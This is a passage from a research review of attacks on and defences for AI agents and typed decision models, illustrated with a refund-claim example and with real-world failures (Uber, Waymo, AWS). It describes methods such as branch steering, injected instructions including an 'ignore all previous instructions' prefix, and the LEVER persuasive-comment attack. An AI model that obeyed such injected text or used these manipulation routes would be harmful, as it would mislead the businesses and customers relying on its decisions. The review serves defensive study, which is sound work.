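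Another attack got past both checks. The researchers altered the pixels of an advertisement so that the vision model chose a different link elsewhere on the page and gave a plausible reason. The advertisement looked like noise, the link was genuine and the reason fitted the task, so neither check flagged a problem. This attack needed access to the vision model's internals, which anyone can get if the model is open. The researchers show it working on one page and don't report its success rate.

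The tested system didn't include CaMeL's data-flow policies, so these results don't show that the policies fail. Foerster and colleagues left them out because a policy depends on what an action means. "Send email to this address" has a clear meaning, but "click at this point on the screen" could open a menu or confirm a bank transfer. They describe their setup as a worst case for this reason.

### Setting limits on each branch

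*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, a system that restores such policies by checking what a click causes instead of the click itself. When a click makes the browser send a request to a website, a program between the browser and the internet inspects the request first. A similar program inspects calls to external tools.

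COBRA's planner writes a branching program from the user's request, as before. A second call to the planner then limits which sites each branch may contact, which operations it may perform and which values it may send. Both steps happen before any model looks at the screen. If the plan needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it. As the program runs, each branch has only its own permissions and those of the branches that contain it. A branch's own permissions expire when the program leaves it.

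The researchers built a benchmark of 101 tasks to test this. Of the attacks that ordinary agents could also face, 94.4% succeeded against a standard computer-use agent and 89.5% against the earlier two-model design. None of the benchmark's 199 attack runs succeeded against COBRA. When the researchers switched off the component that each group of attacks targeted, 87.6% of the attacks succeeded. COBRA's success rate on harmless tasks was 97% of the earlier design's, and it blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs.

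The zero success rate for attacks is impressive but needs some qualification. An attack counts as successful if a harmful action gets past the limits in force at that point, which is what COBRA's checks are meant to prevent. The attacker in these tests knows how COBRA works but can't adapt to the particular plan, whereas Foerster and colleagues assumed an attacker who could roughly predict the plan.

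Much of the protection also depends on a *site map*, a list of the operations a website offers and the values each one takes. Without one, COBRA can only limit which sites the agent contacts. When tested without site maps on WASP, an existing benchmark of web attacks, it stopped all five attacks that involved another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the user had asked for. For example, a user asks the agent to comment on a software project, and the attack makes it add an access key to a project on the same site. With site maps, COBRA blocked all 19. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of a permitted comment, which no check on the form of a request can stop.

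Few websites publish such a list. Zingrillo and colleagues wrote a program that drafts one by exploring a site. Its drafts contained every necessary operation for 18 of 25 tasks on one benchmark and 18 of 26 on another. Someone has to review each draft and update it when the site changes. Site owners could do this best, but those who earn revenue from advertising may prefer human visitors to agents.

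COBRA's measured effect on usefulness depends on the comparison. On 361 tasks, a small vision model solved 23.5% alone and 36.8% in COBRA with GPT-5 as its planner. Most of that gain probably comes from adding GPT-5, which could hide any loss caused by the defence. When Claude Sonnet 5 handled both planning and vision, it solved 38.8% of the tasks in COBRA, compared with 51.0% as an ordinary agent. All these figures allow up to five attempts per task.

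### What the limits can do for a refund

The shop can use the same idea without a planner. Its code can take the refund amount from the order record and send the money only to the card used for the order. Then nothing in the customer's message can raise the amount or redirect the payment, whatever the extractor outputs.

Other policies control which data may reach which tool. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) write such policies as logical rules. For instance, their system can block an agent from contacting the internet after it has read sensitive files, even if the task allows each step separately. The system correctly classified all 20 of their test scenarios, but so did a hand-written program and a language model given the same policy. Performance fell considerably when the researchers removed the rules about combinations of steps, so those rules mattered more than the choice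 of technology. A shop could use a rule like this to stop an agent that has read one customer's address from including it in a reply to another customer.

None of this helps with "arrived damaged", because the shop has no trusted record of the kettle's condition on arrival. A carrier's inspection report would be one, if the shop could get it. Zingrillo and colleagues describe a similar gap in COBRA. If a checkout request contains only item numbers, COBRA has no price to check, and the agent has to read the total from the screen, where it may confuse the real price with one in an advertisement.

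### When a model writes the rules

Another weak point in COBRA is that a model writes its limits. If the model makes a limit too loose, the code will still enforce it as written. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) examines how often model-written rules go wrong. In its system, a model turns a company's written policy into rules that allow or block each tool call, and ordinary code checks the rules before anyone relies on them. The system treats the model's rules as untrusted input, much as CaMeL treats an address found in an email.

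Many of the rules were faulty. A retail policy required customers to be authenticated at the start of a conversation, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. The blocked tools included the two that authenticate customers, so no conversation could have started. An airline rule required the customer's approval just to look up a flight's status. Other rules depended on information that the tool they applied to never receives.

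Code can find such faults by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their inputs. It repaired or rejected 37% of the 79 candidate rules for the airline and 13% of the 53 for the retailer. In a separate test with every check switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work at all. A frontier model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better model doesn't remove the need for checking.

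On a benchmark of simulated customer service, the checks cut the share of the agent's changes to bookings and orders that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues measured this with separate, hand-written rules that cover only part of each policy, so they did not measure violations of the remaining clauses.

A rule that never applies can go undetected until somebody attacks, whereas a rule that blocks everything is easy to notice. For three of AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, the policy essentially allowed the agent to contact only people the user had named. The model often chose a test that looks for an input called "recipient". Some tools have no input with that name (one uses "recipients" instead), so the test let every call to those tools through.

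One static check catches this mismatch and substitutes a broader test. Yu and colleagues ran attacks on rules compiled with and without it, and counted those that succeeded through an action the agent actually took:

| Workplace | Attack success without the check | Attack success with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Slack (chat) | 14.3% | 0.0% |
| Travel | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| Office workspace | 7.3% | 0.0% |

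Only the Slack row isolates the effect of the check, because the model wrote new rules for the other two comparisons. But when the researchers applied the repair to the original rules and replayed the attacks, the repair blocked at least one of the attacker's actions in every attack that had succeeded.

### The price in usefulness

The repaired rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work:

| Workplace | Harmless tasks completed, no defence | Rules without the check | Rules with the check |
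|---|---|---|---|
| Slack (chat) | 90.5% | 57.1% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 75.0% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| Office workspace | 87.5% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

On Slack, the defended agent was close to useless. A typical task there is to summarise an article that Bob posted and send the summary to the team. The agent has to open a link it found in a message, and an attacker's link would reach it the same way, so a rule that admits only what the user has named blocks both. In a fourth workplace, a bank, the rules reduced completed tasks from 79.2% to 70.8%, a drop small enough to be chance. The user had usually named the person to pay or had paid them before, but the rules did block payment of a legitimate bill whose account number appeared only on the bill.

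The bank's rules let some attacks partly succeed for the same reason. In 8 of 288 attack runs, the agent made a payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to someone already in the user's transaction history. The rules allowed these payments because they followed a policy that treated everyone in that history as a trusted recipient.

Strict data-flow rules therefore barely limit an agent's usefulness when the user supplies the important values, but they limit it a lot when the agent's job is to act on what it reads, as with refunds. A rule that let only the shop's own records count would be very secure, but it would defeat the purpose of the agent by refusing every damage claim.

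AgentDojo has no policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote their own, and for these three workplaces some clauses address exactly what the attacks target. The attack rates with the check on may therefore be lower than a company would get with its own policy documents. Yu and colleagues also haven't released their program.

### Rules that work but mean the wrong thing

Checking a rule against a list of tools can't show whether the rule matches the policy's meaning. The airline's policy bars passengers from modifying basic economy flights, but another clause lets them change cabin on those flights. The compiled rule blocked both kinds of change. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing them with the compiled rules didn't reveal it. The researchers found it only when they had another model review individual refusals and compared its verdicts with the records.

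A telephone company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model wrote a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The rule passed every structural check, but Yu and colleagues caught the error by testing it on recorded conversations in which an undefended agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations.

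A shop that had a model write its refund rule could likewise check each condition against last year's claims and look for any that refuses most of the refunds its staff approved. This would catch an inverted condition, such as one that pays only when the kettle did *not* arrive damaged, but it would miss a condition that never refuses anything, because that condition allows every approved refund. To find those, the shop needs to test each condition on at least one claim it should refuse, such as one for a kettle that cost $250 or arrived 40 days ago.

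## Attacks on models that return only a typed answer

Branch steering works because an agent's plan depends on short answers, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. Several companies now sell *typed decision models*, which take a case and a question and return only a probability, one of several options, or a score. Code then acts on the answer.

The best known is Jev, which Besanson tested as an extractor. The company TypeSafe AI released it in September 2026. Its founder, Almeida (2026), in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, sums it up as "unstructured state in, typed probabilistic decisions out". The *state* is the material about the case, such as an email and an order record. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes three kinds of question:

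- A yes-or-no question returns the probability that a statement is true.
- A choice question returns one of the listed options, with a probability for each.
- A score question returns a number on a scale whose levels the developer has described.

Smith (2026) reports in *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* that Microsoft sells a rival to Jev, and Rao (2026) writes in *Decision models like Jev don’t explain their answers* that Cloudflare and OpenAI do too. These models are fast and very cheap. Almeida writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in that a model with no text output can't make up a name or a clause, but it can still give a probability of 0.95 to a false statement.

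A shop could use such a model in two ways. In an example from AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Jev estimates whether a customer is asking for a refund, while code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit. This is a split pipeline with Jev as the extractor. The shop could instead give Jev the policy and have it choose between "approve" and "manual review", so that the model makes the decision. The attacks are similar in both designs because the attacker needs to change the answer to one typed question.

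### Instructions hidden in the case

*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested Jev on 510 cases from InjecAgent, a public collection of prompt injections. Each case contains a user's request and the output of a tool the agent has just used, with an attacker's instruction hidden in that output. Jev chose the next action from three options, which were normally to finish the user's task, to use the same tool again, or to use the tool the attacker wanted.

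Jev chose the attacker's tool in 9 cases, or 1.8%. A stronger version of the attack, which began with an order to ignore all previous instructions, never succeeded. Wu and Lim then let a simulated attacker see Jev's probabilities and make 24 attempts to improve each text. This raised the successes to 18, or 3.5%. The true rate could be from 0% to 10%, because 14 of the 18 successes had the same goal, an emergency dispatch.

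The typed answer limits what a successful attack can achieve. Jev can't return a fourth action or copy the attacker's instruction into a message that another model will read. It is less clear whether typed answers also make a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, because Wu and Lim didn't run a text-writing model on the same cases.

The 1.8% is probably too low for refunds. The attackers in these cases wanted something unrelated to the user's request, and the right action usually led by a wide margin. A dishonest customer wants a refund, which is one of the ordinary answers, and also writes most of what the model reads. The improved attack succeeded in 5 of the 30 cases where the tool's output was mainly the attacker's text, compared with 13 of the other 480. Wu and Lim noticed this pattern only after the experiment, so it needs a proper test.

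### When a changed answer is a wrong answer

An attacker can also add sentences to the story without including any instructions. *JevOut* (2026) inserted natural-sounding sentences into each case and changed 312 of Jev's 508 correct answers (61.4%) to a chosen wrong option. However, the inserted sentences could contain new facts. If the attacker adds that the kettle leaks, changing the answer from "undamaged" to "damaged" may be correct.

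In *Same Facts, Different Decision*, Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) try to separate errors from justified changes. They use the same formula as the earlier error arithmetic, D = R(F), where the rule R and the facts F determine the correct decision D. R is the question, including its options and the test it applies. Only the case record and sources the application has authorised may supply or change F. A change of decision is *legitimate* if an authorised change in the facts explains it, and any other change is a *manipulation*.

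This gives a way to recognise errors. Suppose a model answers correctly, then changes its answer after an outsider adds comments containing no new facts. Neither R nor F has changed, so the correct decision hasn't either, and the new answer must be wrong, without anyone having to judge it on its merits.

Their attack, LEVER, applies this idea. One model writes short comments supporting a wrong answer, and the application appends them to the case with a label marking them as external. Before a comment reaches Jev, a separate model checks it without being shown the correct answer or how well earlier comments worked. The checker lists every claim about the case that the record neither contains nor implies, and rejects the comment if there are any. It also rejects comments that contradict the record, rewrite the question, include instructions on what to answer, or are falsely presented as official.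 Comments may include general knowledge and interpretations of recorded facts. LEVER then builds on the comments that move Jev's answer furthest in the wrong direction.

Wang and colleagues attacked 216 questions that Jev had answered correctly, from three public benchmarks. They counted a success only if the answer passed the boundary by a clear margin:

| Benchmark | Answers changed | Changed, and passed a later check |
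|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 20 of 91 | 16 |
| Questions about a long story | 44 of 67 | 40 |
| Ratings of a review's tone | 11 of 58 | 9 |
| All | 75 of 216 (34.7%) | 65 of 216 (30.1%) |

The last column shows the results of a second check by a model that had no part in the attack. It rejected 10 of the 75 successes, so 30.1% is the safer figure. Two people also examined 30 of the successes and never agreed that one contained a new fact, but they agreed that 17 of 30 successes from *JevOut*'s method did.

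The changes were not random variation either. Asking the same question again, with no comments, produced a different answer only 1.4% of the time. When Wang and colleagues repeated each of the 75 successful attacks five times, 72 worked every time.

LEVER was more effective against five other typed decision models, none with more than 9 billion parameters. It changed 47% to 67% of their correct answers, compared with 15% to 31% of Jev's on the same questions. The main experiments used a model with 12 billion parameters to write the comments. Replacing it with a stronger model raised the checked success rate against Jev from 34% to 58% on a subset of the questions.

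Unlike most customers, this attacker knows the correct answer, sees Jev's probabilities and can make the roughly 14 queries needed for each success. A shop can remove much of this advantage by reporting only "approved" or "refused" and limiting how often a customer can resubmit a claim. But one crude attack needed none of these advantages. A single note in which an observer named a wrong answer, without giving a reason, changed half of Jev's answers about the long stories but none of its answers about short passages.

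### Arguing about the facts or about the standard

LEVER's comments take four routes, which Wang and colleagues adapted from theories of how people attack an argument. Suppose that a kettle arrived with a two-centimetre scratch on the underside and works perfectly, and the shop wouldn't normally count that as damage. The customer wants "arrived damaged: true" and tells no lies:

| Route | What the comment does | What the customer might argue | What it is about |
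|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Rereads a recorded fact | Two centimetres is long for such a small base | The facts |
| Inference | Adds a step or an exception | Any mark on a new product shows poor handling, which is damage | The facts, the standard or both |
| Criterion | Rereads the question's test | "Damaged" means anything short of new condition | The standard |
| Alternative answer | Presents the wrong answer as the better fit | "True" describes this kettle better than "false" | Usually both |

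An evaluative field is therefore vulnerable even if the extractor gets every basic fact right. The customer and the shop agree about the scratch, its length and position, and an auditor who checks the message against the kettle will find nothing false. The customer's argument can influence the model's answer on the part of the question that the form leaves open. The disagreement test is meant to identify fields with this kind of opening, but here only one side of the disagreement has written to the model.

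On average, the criterion route moved Jev's answers two to four times as far as any other route, and it accounted for 62% of the successes that needed only one comment. Reinterpreting the test arguably changes the question, which the attack was not supposed to do. When Wang and colleagues removed this route, the attack still changed 15 answers in a subset of 58, compared with 20 before.

Wang and colleagues explain the results in nearly the same way as Hart explained his rule about vehicles in a park. A question rarely specifies how its test applies to every case, and a comment can supply an interpretation where the question gives none. The researchers expect the attack to work best on overall judgments and worst where a rule can be checked mechanically.

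Their benchmarks are only a rough test of this. The questions about long stories were the easiest to attack, but long stories are also harder to understand, and some of the questions seem to be factual, such as where somebody would look for their keys. LEVER also changed about a fifth of the answers about short passages, so basic facts are not immune, and it's hard to say how much more exposed an evaluative field is. A shop could measure the difference by having its extractor return both the length of the scratch and "arrived damaged" for the same claims, with and without a persuasive message.

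A large difference would strengthen the case for narrow fields, because arguing about what "damaged" means can't change a comparison that code makes.

One result in the paper's appendix complicates the claim that every changed answer was wrong. The two annotators agreed well on whether a text added a new fact, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their kappa on whether the text changed the correct decision was only 0.08, rising to 0.14 after clearer instructions. Kappa can be low when nearly all the answers are the same, so they may have disagreed less often than these values suggest. But the proof that a changed answer is wrong assumes that R gives one correct answer for the given facts. If a question's test is open enough to interpretation, the benchmark's answer may be just one reasonable reading, and the comment may have moved Jev to another.

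This hardly matters to a shop, which wants two customers with the same scratch to get the same result. If customers can argue the model from one reasonable reading to another, those who argue better will get better results.

### Correct answers in the wrong place

A model can also resist every argument and still contribute to a wrong decision. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DICE*, studied pipelines in which other language models surround Jev. One extracts the state from a document, one writes the question, and one passes Jev's answer on to a fixed decision rule. The researchers altered the output of one of these models at a time and left Jev alone:

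| What they altered | Example | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The extracted state | A credential's expiry date moves up to five days later | 6 of 6 |
| The question | The question asks whether to withhold permission, but the code still reads "yes" as approval | 11 of 12 |
| The use of the answer | The rule receives an answer from before a suspension | 12 of 12 |

In all 29 of these wrong approvals, Jev correctly answered the question it received about the state it received. Dong and colleagues didn't count the remaining case because Jev got the reversed question wrong.

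An auditor who checks Jev's answers against its questions would find nothing wrong, but the value that reaches the decision rule is false in every case. The rule receives "permission: yes" for somebody who has no permission. The auditor therefore also has to compare the findings with the original document and with what they mean in the rule.

This small pilot used cases designed so that one change would reverse the decision. It also assumes that an attacker already controls one of the surrounding models and doesn't show how they would get that control. So it's unsurprising that the decisions changed, and we can't infer from the results how often this happens in practice. The results are more useful for deciding where to put checks.

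Each type of alteration needed its own check. Comparing the extracted state with the source document stopped all six attacks that altered the state, but it rejected 3 of 36 valid cases. Those 36 included rewordings and renewals of the same 12 records, so the false alarm rate is quite uncertain. Checking that the question matched the policy's meaning missed 11 of the 12 reversed questions, because they still contained all of the policy's conditions. Testing whether "yes" meant approval caught all 12. Tying each answer to the exact request that produced it caught every outdated answer.

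A shop with a fixed form avoids two of these problems with almost no extra work. A person writes each question once, and code passes the answer to the rule, so there are no extra models to corrupt. The shop could still use an outdated answer, for instance if it stored "arrived damaged: false" and didn't ask again when the customer sent a better photograph.

### The Provenance Gate

Wang and colleagues tested three defences against persuasive comments: telling the model to ignore them, marking them off from the record, and repeating the task after them. These defences blocked 41% to 57% of the recorded attacks on Jev. However, an attacker can tailor the comments to any defence that still requires the model to read them. When LEVER could adapt to each defence, it succeeded only 24% to 38% less often than before.

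Their own defence, the *Provenance Gate*, decides by source. It divides the material into the record, entries from authorised sources, and entries from everyone else. Then it asks the model the question again without the unauthorised entries and returns that answer:

```
decision = model's answer to (record + authorised entries)
```

If the unauthorised entries changed the answer, the gate withholds the change and reports it. If an authorised entry changes the decision, the gate also queries the model on whether that entry altered the facts or reinterpreted the rule. Reinterpretations go to a person, as do cases where the model's answer falls exactly on a boundary.

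The gate's output depends only on queries that leave out the unauthorised entries, so no text in those entries can affect it. This proof assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same input and that the application labels every source correctly. An attacker who can add unlabelled text to the record can therefore defeat the gate.

The gate blocked all 75 recorded attacks on Jev, which the proof more or less guaranteed. A test with 18 artificial records checked whether useful updates still got through. The gate accepted every authorised change of fact when Jev was the model, but it held back 45.5% of them with the smallest of the other models, because that model often misclassified new facts as new rules.

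The guarantee covers outside influence, not accuracy. If the model misreads the record, the gate returns the misreading. If an outsider points out a real mistake, the gate holds that comment back too. Until an authorised reviewer takes it up, its only effect is to set off an alert.

### When the outsider is the only witness

Treating outsiders' input as unauthorised is sensible for a support ticket on which strangers can comment. In a refund claim, the customer is the outsider and also the only person who saw the kettle unpacked. If the shop labels the customer's message and photograph as unauthorised, the gate has to answer "arrived damaged" from the order record, which contains nothing about damage. If the shop labels them as authorised, the customer can change the decision and the proof no longer protects the shop.

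The shop could try to authorise the customer on facts but not on standards. The gate's question about reinterpreted rules seems well suited to this, and Wang and colleagues tested it as a filter on outside comments. The filter flagged 46 of 51 comments that reinterpreted the criterion. When LEVER adapted to the filter, the attack succeeded on 8 of 60 questions, compared with 21 without it, and mostly switched to the other routes. The filter was the most robust of the defences that read the comments. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many helpful comments it would discard, and honest customers often mix facts with opinions about what they deserve.

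Splitting the reading into two stages might work better. One call could extract narrow facts from the message and the photograph, such as the length of a crack and whether the kettle switches on. A second call could then use only those facts to decide whether the kettle arrived damaged. The second call would not include the customer's arguments, although they could still influence the extracted facts. The list of facts would still have gaps, and the shop would need to keep free text off it, since that text could carry the arguments into the second call.

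### Evidence that counts but can't change the policy

*TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from a case much closer to the shop's. A company lets its model approve service-fee refunds of up to $5 and sends everything else to a person. The customer's email contains the amount. The model should approve a request for $3 and send a request for $200 to manual review, even if the email asking for $200 also includes an instruction to skip the checks.

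This gives two requirements. *Policy authority* means that evidence may not redefine the decision criteria, and *evidence responsiveness* means that relevant facts must still be able to change the answer. A model that ignored the email altogether would get a perfect score on a test of policy authority alone.

TrustJev builds both into the way a model scores its options. It gives each option a score from the policy and the list of options, without access to the evidence. The same trusted text sets a limit, β. The model then reads the evidence and corrects each score, but no correction can be larger than β in either direction:

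```
final score = policy score + correction from evidence
              (correction between −β and +β)
```

Suppose the policy's preferred option leads its nearest rival by m. At worst, the evidence lowers the leader by β and raises the rival by β, which closes the gap by 2β. If m is greater than 2β, the evidence cannot change the outcome.

This guarantee is useful only when the policy alone settles the answer. When the answer depends on the customer's email, a large initial lead for one answer would keep the facts from affecting the result, so the model is trained to start without a strong preference. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the guarantee covered every case that the policy alone could settle and none that needed evidence. For refund claims, which always need evidence, TrustJev's resistance comes from training on pairs of similar cases. The answer had to stay the same when an inserted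 instruction left the facts alone, and change when an edit altered a decisive fact.

The training seems to have worked well against injected instructions. Xu and colleagues compared TrustJev with 14 alternatives on three sets of tasks, using a score that combines accuracy with and without attacks. TrustJev came first on all three, but led the best alternative by only 0.57 to 1.05 percentage points. Its lead was larger when they tried 32 attacks on each case, a test that is more relevant to a shop whose customers can try again. TrustJev answered all 32 correctly in 95.77% of cases, compared with 80.98% for the next best model.

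The 32 attacks were fixed in advance, so the test doesn't show how TrustJev would do against an attacker who adapts, as LEVER does. The attacks also relied on instructions and spoofed results, and comments that only argue about the standard might be harder to resist. TrustJev also isn't meant to detect lies. If a customer who paid a $200 fee asks for $3 back, the model should approve the request. If the customer falsely describes the kettle as cracked, the model should treat that as a fact too.

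Xu and colleagues also included a split pipeline in one comparison. They took real security alerts from nearly ten companies in one group, wrote attacks that tried to make serious alerts look minor or ordinary ones look urgent, and measured how well each system classified the attacked alerts:

| System | Accuracy | Serious alerts downgraded | Ordinary alerts upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustJev | 97.65% | 2.35% | 2.36% |
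| Jev | 92.56% | 16.53% | 0% |
| Extraction followed by rules | 61.63% | 6.09% | 64.79% |

The split pipeline did far worse than either model deciding alone. The inserted text caused it to extract false facts, which the rules then used. Replacing the rules with a different classifier while keeping the extraction left the share of ordinary alerts wrongly upgraded unchanged, which suggests that the extraction caused the errors.

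This result doesn't show that split pipelines in general are easy to attack. The extractor was presumably a set of hand-written text patterns, because extraction and rules together took less than a hundredth of a millisecond per alert, far too fast for a language model. A pattern that matches the word "critical" will match it in an attacker's sentence as well as in a genuine log. A fairer comparison would use TrustJev or Jev as the extractor, have it answer one narrow question per field, and let the rules set the severity level.

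## Reports from systems in use

In an attack experiment, the researchers choose which part of the system to corrupt. Reports on working systems and prototypes describe unplanned failures, so they can show whether people could later trace the fault to the observation, the form (which programmers call the *schema*) or the rule.

Reports from systems in use can't show how often failures happen. Companies mostly publish problems they have solved, regulators investigate cases where somebody complained or got hurt, and few reports include the number of decisions that went well.

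### Complete forms and true forms

Microsoft engineers built a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the next crew, a compliance dashboard and an audit trail. According to Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026), the first version gave a model the whole log and asked for the whole summary in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. The next crew might have seen an empty list of pending tasks when there were several.

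The engineers then listed every field in a spreadsheet and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them. These "copy from source" fields included the time of each entry, its ID and the severity that the operator had assigned. The other fields needed a model, for instance to classify an event, decide whether a problem was still active, or find follow-up tasks in a handover note.

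In the new version, code copies the first group of fields. The model fills in only the second group and attaches a log entry ID to each answer. Code then merges the two groups, and if the model has output a value for a copied field, it keeps the copied value and logs the attempt. Finally, the model links the summary's conclusions to log entries, the step the engineers have validated least.

This raised the share of complete summaries from 0% to 47%, presumably 7 of the 15 test logs. In every remaining failure, the operator had logged no system conditions during the shift. Sometimes the model correctly found nothing to put in a section, but the merging code left the section blank, so a reader couldn't tell a quiet shift from a software bug. The engineers made the code record what it had checked and that it had found nothing. Completeness rose to 73% and then to 100%. The model's omissions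 caused the original failures, but the later ones came largely from the form and the surrounding code.

These percentages measure the form of the summaries, not their accuracy. JSON is valid if a program can parse it, and a summary is complete if every required section contains something. A summary that lists a repaired pump as still leaking would pass both tests. The final improvements came from code that fills in a section when there is nothing to report, which doesn't require the model to read any better. Completeness stayed at 100% when the engineers switched to another model, but that is little evidence of how well the new model reads, because the code fills in empty sections.

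The copied fields matched the log in every test, but if an operator entered the wrong severity, the summary will repeat it. Microsoft gives no accuracy figures for the fields that need a model, and all 15 logs were synthetic.

### Translating before proving

Amazon sells a more ambitious system, Automated Reasoning checks, which tests whether a chatbot's answer agrees with a company's policy. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). Its documentation, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, shows that the mathematics covers only the second of the system's two steps.

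First, language models translate the conversation into values for a fixed list of variables. Then a *solver*, a program that determines whether logical statements can all be true together, compares those values with the policy's rules. The models act as the extractor and the solver applies the rule. In one example, a full-time employee with 18 months of service is told that they can take parental leave. The rule is

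```
full-time  and  months of service > 12   =>   eligible for parental leave
```

If the translation is right, the solver can prove that the answer follows from the policy. But AWS warns that the translation "may contain errors", and tells developers who are certain of their rules to check the translation first when a result is wrong. The rules also need checking, because models produce them as well as the translation, extracting them from the company's documents. AWS supplies a report linking each rule to the sentences it came from.

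Several models translate the text independently, and the confidence score is the share of them that produce equivalent translations. If the score is below the developer's minimum, the system returns "translation ambiguous" and shows up to two competing readings, with scenarios in which they would differ. AWS ranks this as the most serious result, ahead of a proven contradiction with the policy. That seems right, because a proof is useful only if the translation is correct.

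However, agreement among models is only a rough guide to accuracy, because models tend to make the same errors. Suppose the policy requires continuous service and an employee writes that they have worked there "for two years, on and off". If every model reports 24 months, the confidence is 1.0 and the solver will prove that the employee is eligible. AWS's remedy is to describe the variable more carefully, for example as the number of complete months of continuous employment. The solver's result can therefore depend on a one-sentence description in ordinary English, and AWS calls these descriptions the most important factor in translation accuracy.

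The form can also lack a variable for a fact that matters. In AWS's example, a student says they can hand in homework late because they have a fake doctor's note. The system may mark this as valid if no variable records whether a note is fake. It will probably list the fake note among the parts it couldn't translate, so the information isn't lost altogether, but the developer's application has to read that list. The checks don't block anything themselves. An application that ignores their results has what Handschuh and colleagues call a Decorative Check.

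AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* states that the checks offer no protection against prompt injection, because they validate whatever text they receive, and recommends adding a separate content filter. The documentation is good evidence of where Amazon expects errors to arise, but it contains no error counts.

### A changing label in Tempe

An older accident shows how a form can turn a wrong observation into a much worse one. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a test car run by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. One part of the car's software identified nearby objects and another planned how to drive around them, though the car used no language model. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated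 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software gave each object a label, such as "vehicle" or "bicycle". It predicted the object's path from its earlier positions and from a typical goal for that label, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
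|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

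The woman was crossing the road the whole time, but after each new label the software treated her as a newly detected object. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even that label might not have been enough to predict her crossing, because the software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could predict that somebody would cross elsewhere only if it kept the same label long enough to use their observed speed.

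Uber's software failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, and it made that failure far more dangerous by discarding her earlier positions when her label changed. It should have kept those positions whatever the label. With them, it could probably have worked out that something was moving towards the car's lane without knowing what it was. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

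The rule then made things worse by delaying braking for one second when the software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, because Uber was worried about false alarms. By then the car could no longer avoid the crash within the system's braking limits, and Uber had designed it to slow down gradually and sound an alert in that situation. After the crash, Uber changed the software to brake as hard as the system allowed in such cases, even if that could only soften the impact.

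The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road, rather than any of the above, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The investigators also blamed Uber for doing too little to keep operators attentive. A shop that sends doubtful claims to an employee relies on a similar safeguard and should check that the employee actually examines them.

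### Floods, school buses and closed lanes

Recent recalls by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, involve several of the same problems. Waymo writes the recall filings itself and submits them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. It doesn't say in them how much of its driving software consists of hand-written rules, so the filings are better evidence about separating observation from decision than about fixed rules.

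The clearest case is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be impassable, and slowed down but didn't stop. The car had observed the hazard correctly but responded wrongly. Knowing this didn't give Waymo an immediate fix, so it first kept its cars away from faster roads when and where they were likely to flood, while it developed a permanent remedy.

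An earlier recall involved both a false finding and a bad rule. Waymo's cars were programmed to move out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing lights then drove on because the software classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle.

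The new prediction method triggered the failure, but the decision rule was also flawed because it let the duty to keep out of the way override the duty to stay stopped. Waymo says the problem appeared only with the new release. A decision rule that seems safe with one extractor can therefore fail with the next, even if nobody edits it. Waymo's fix included giving priority to staying stopped for the bus.

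In a third recall, Waymo did not separate failures of perception from failures of judgment. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers cars that drove into freeway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix, the cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo attributes this to wrongly prioritising other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone." Different cars may have failed in different ways, or Waymo may have known more than it reported. Its remedy changed both recognition and priorities.

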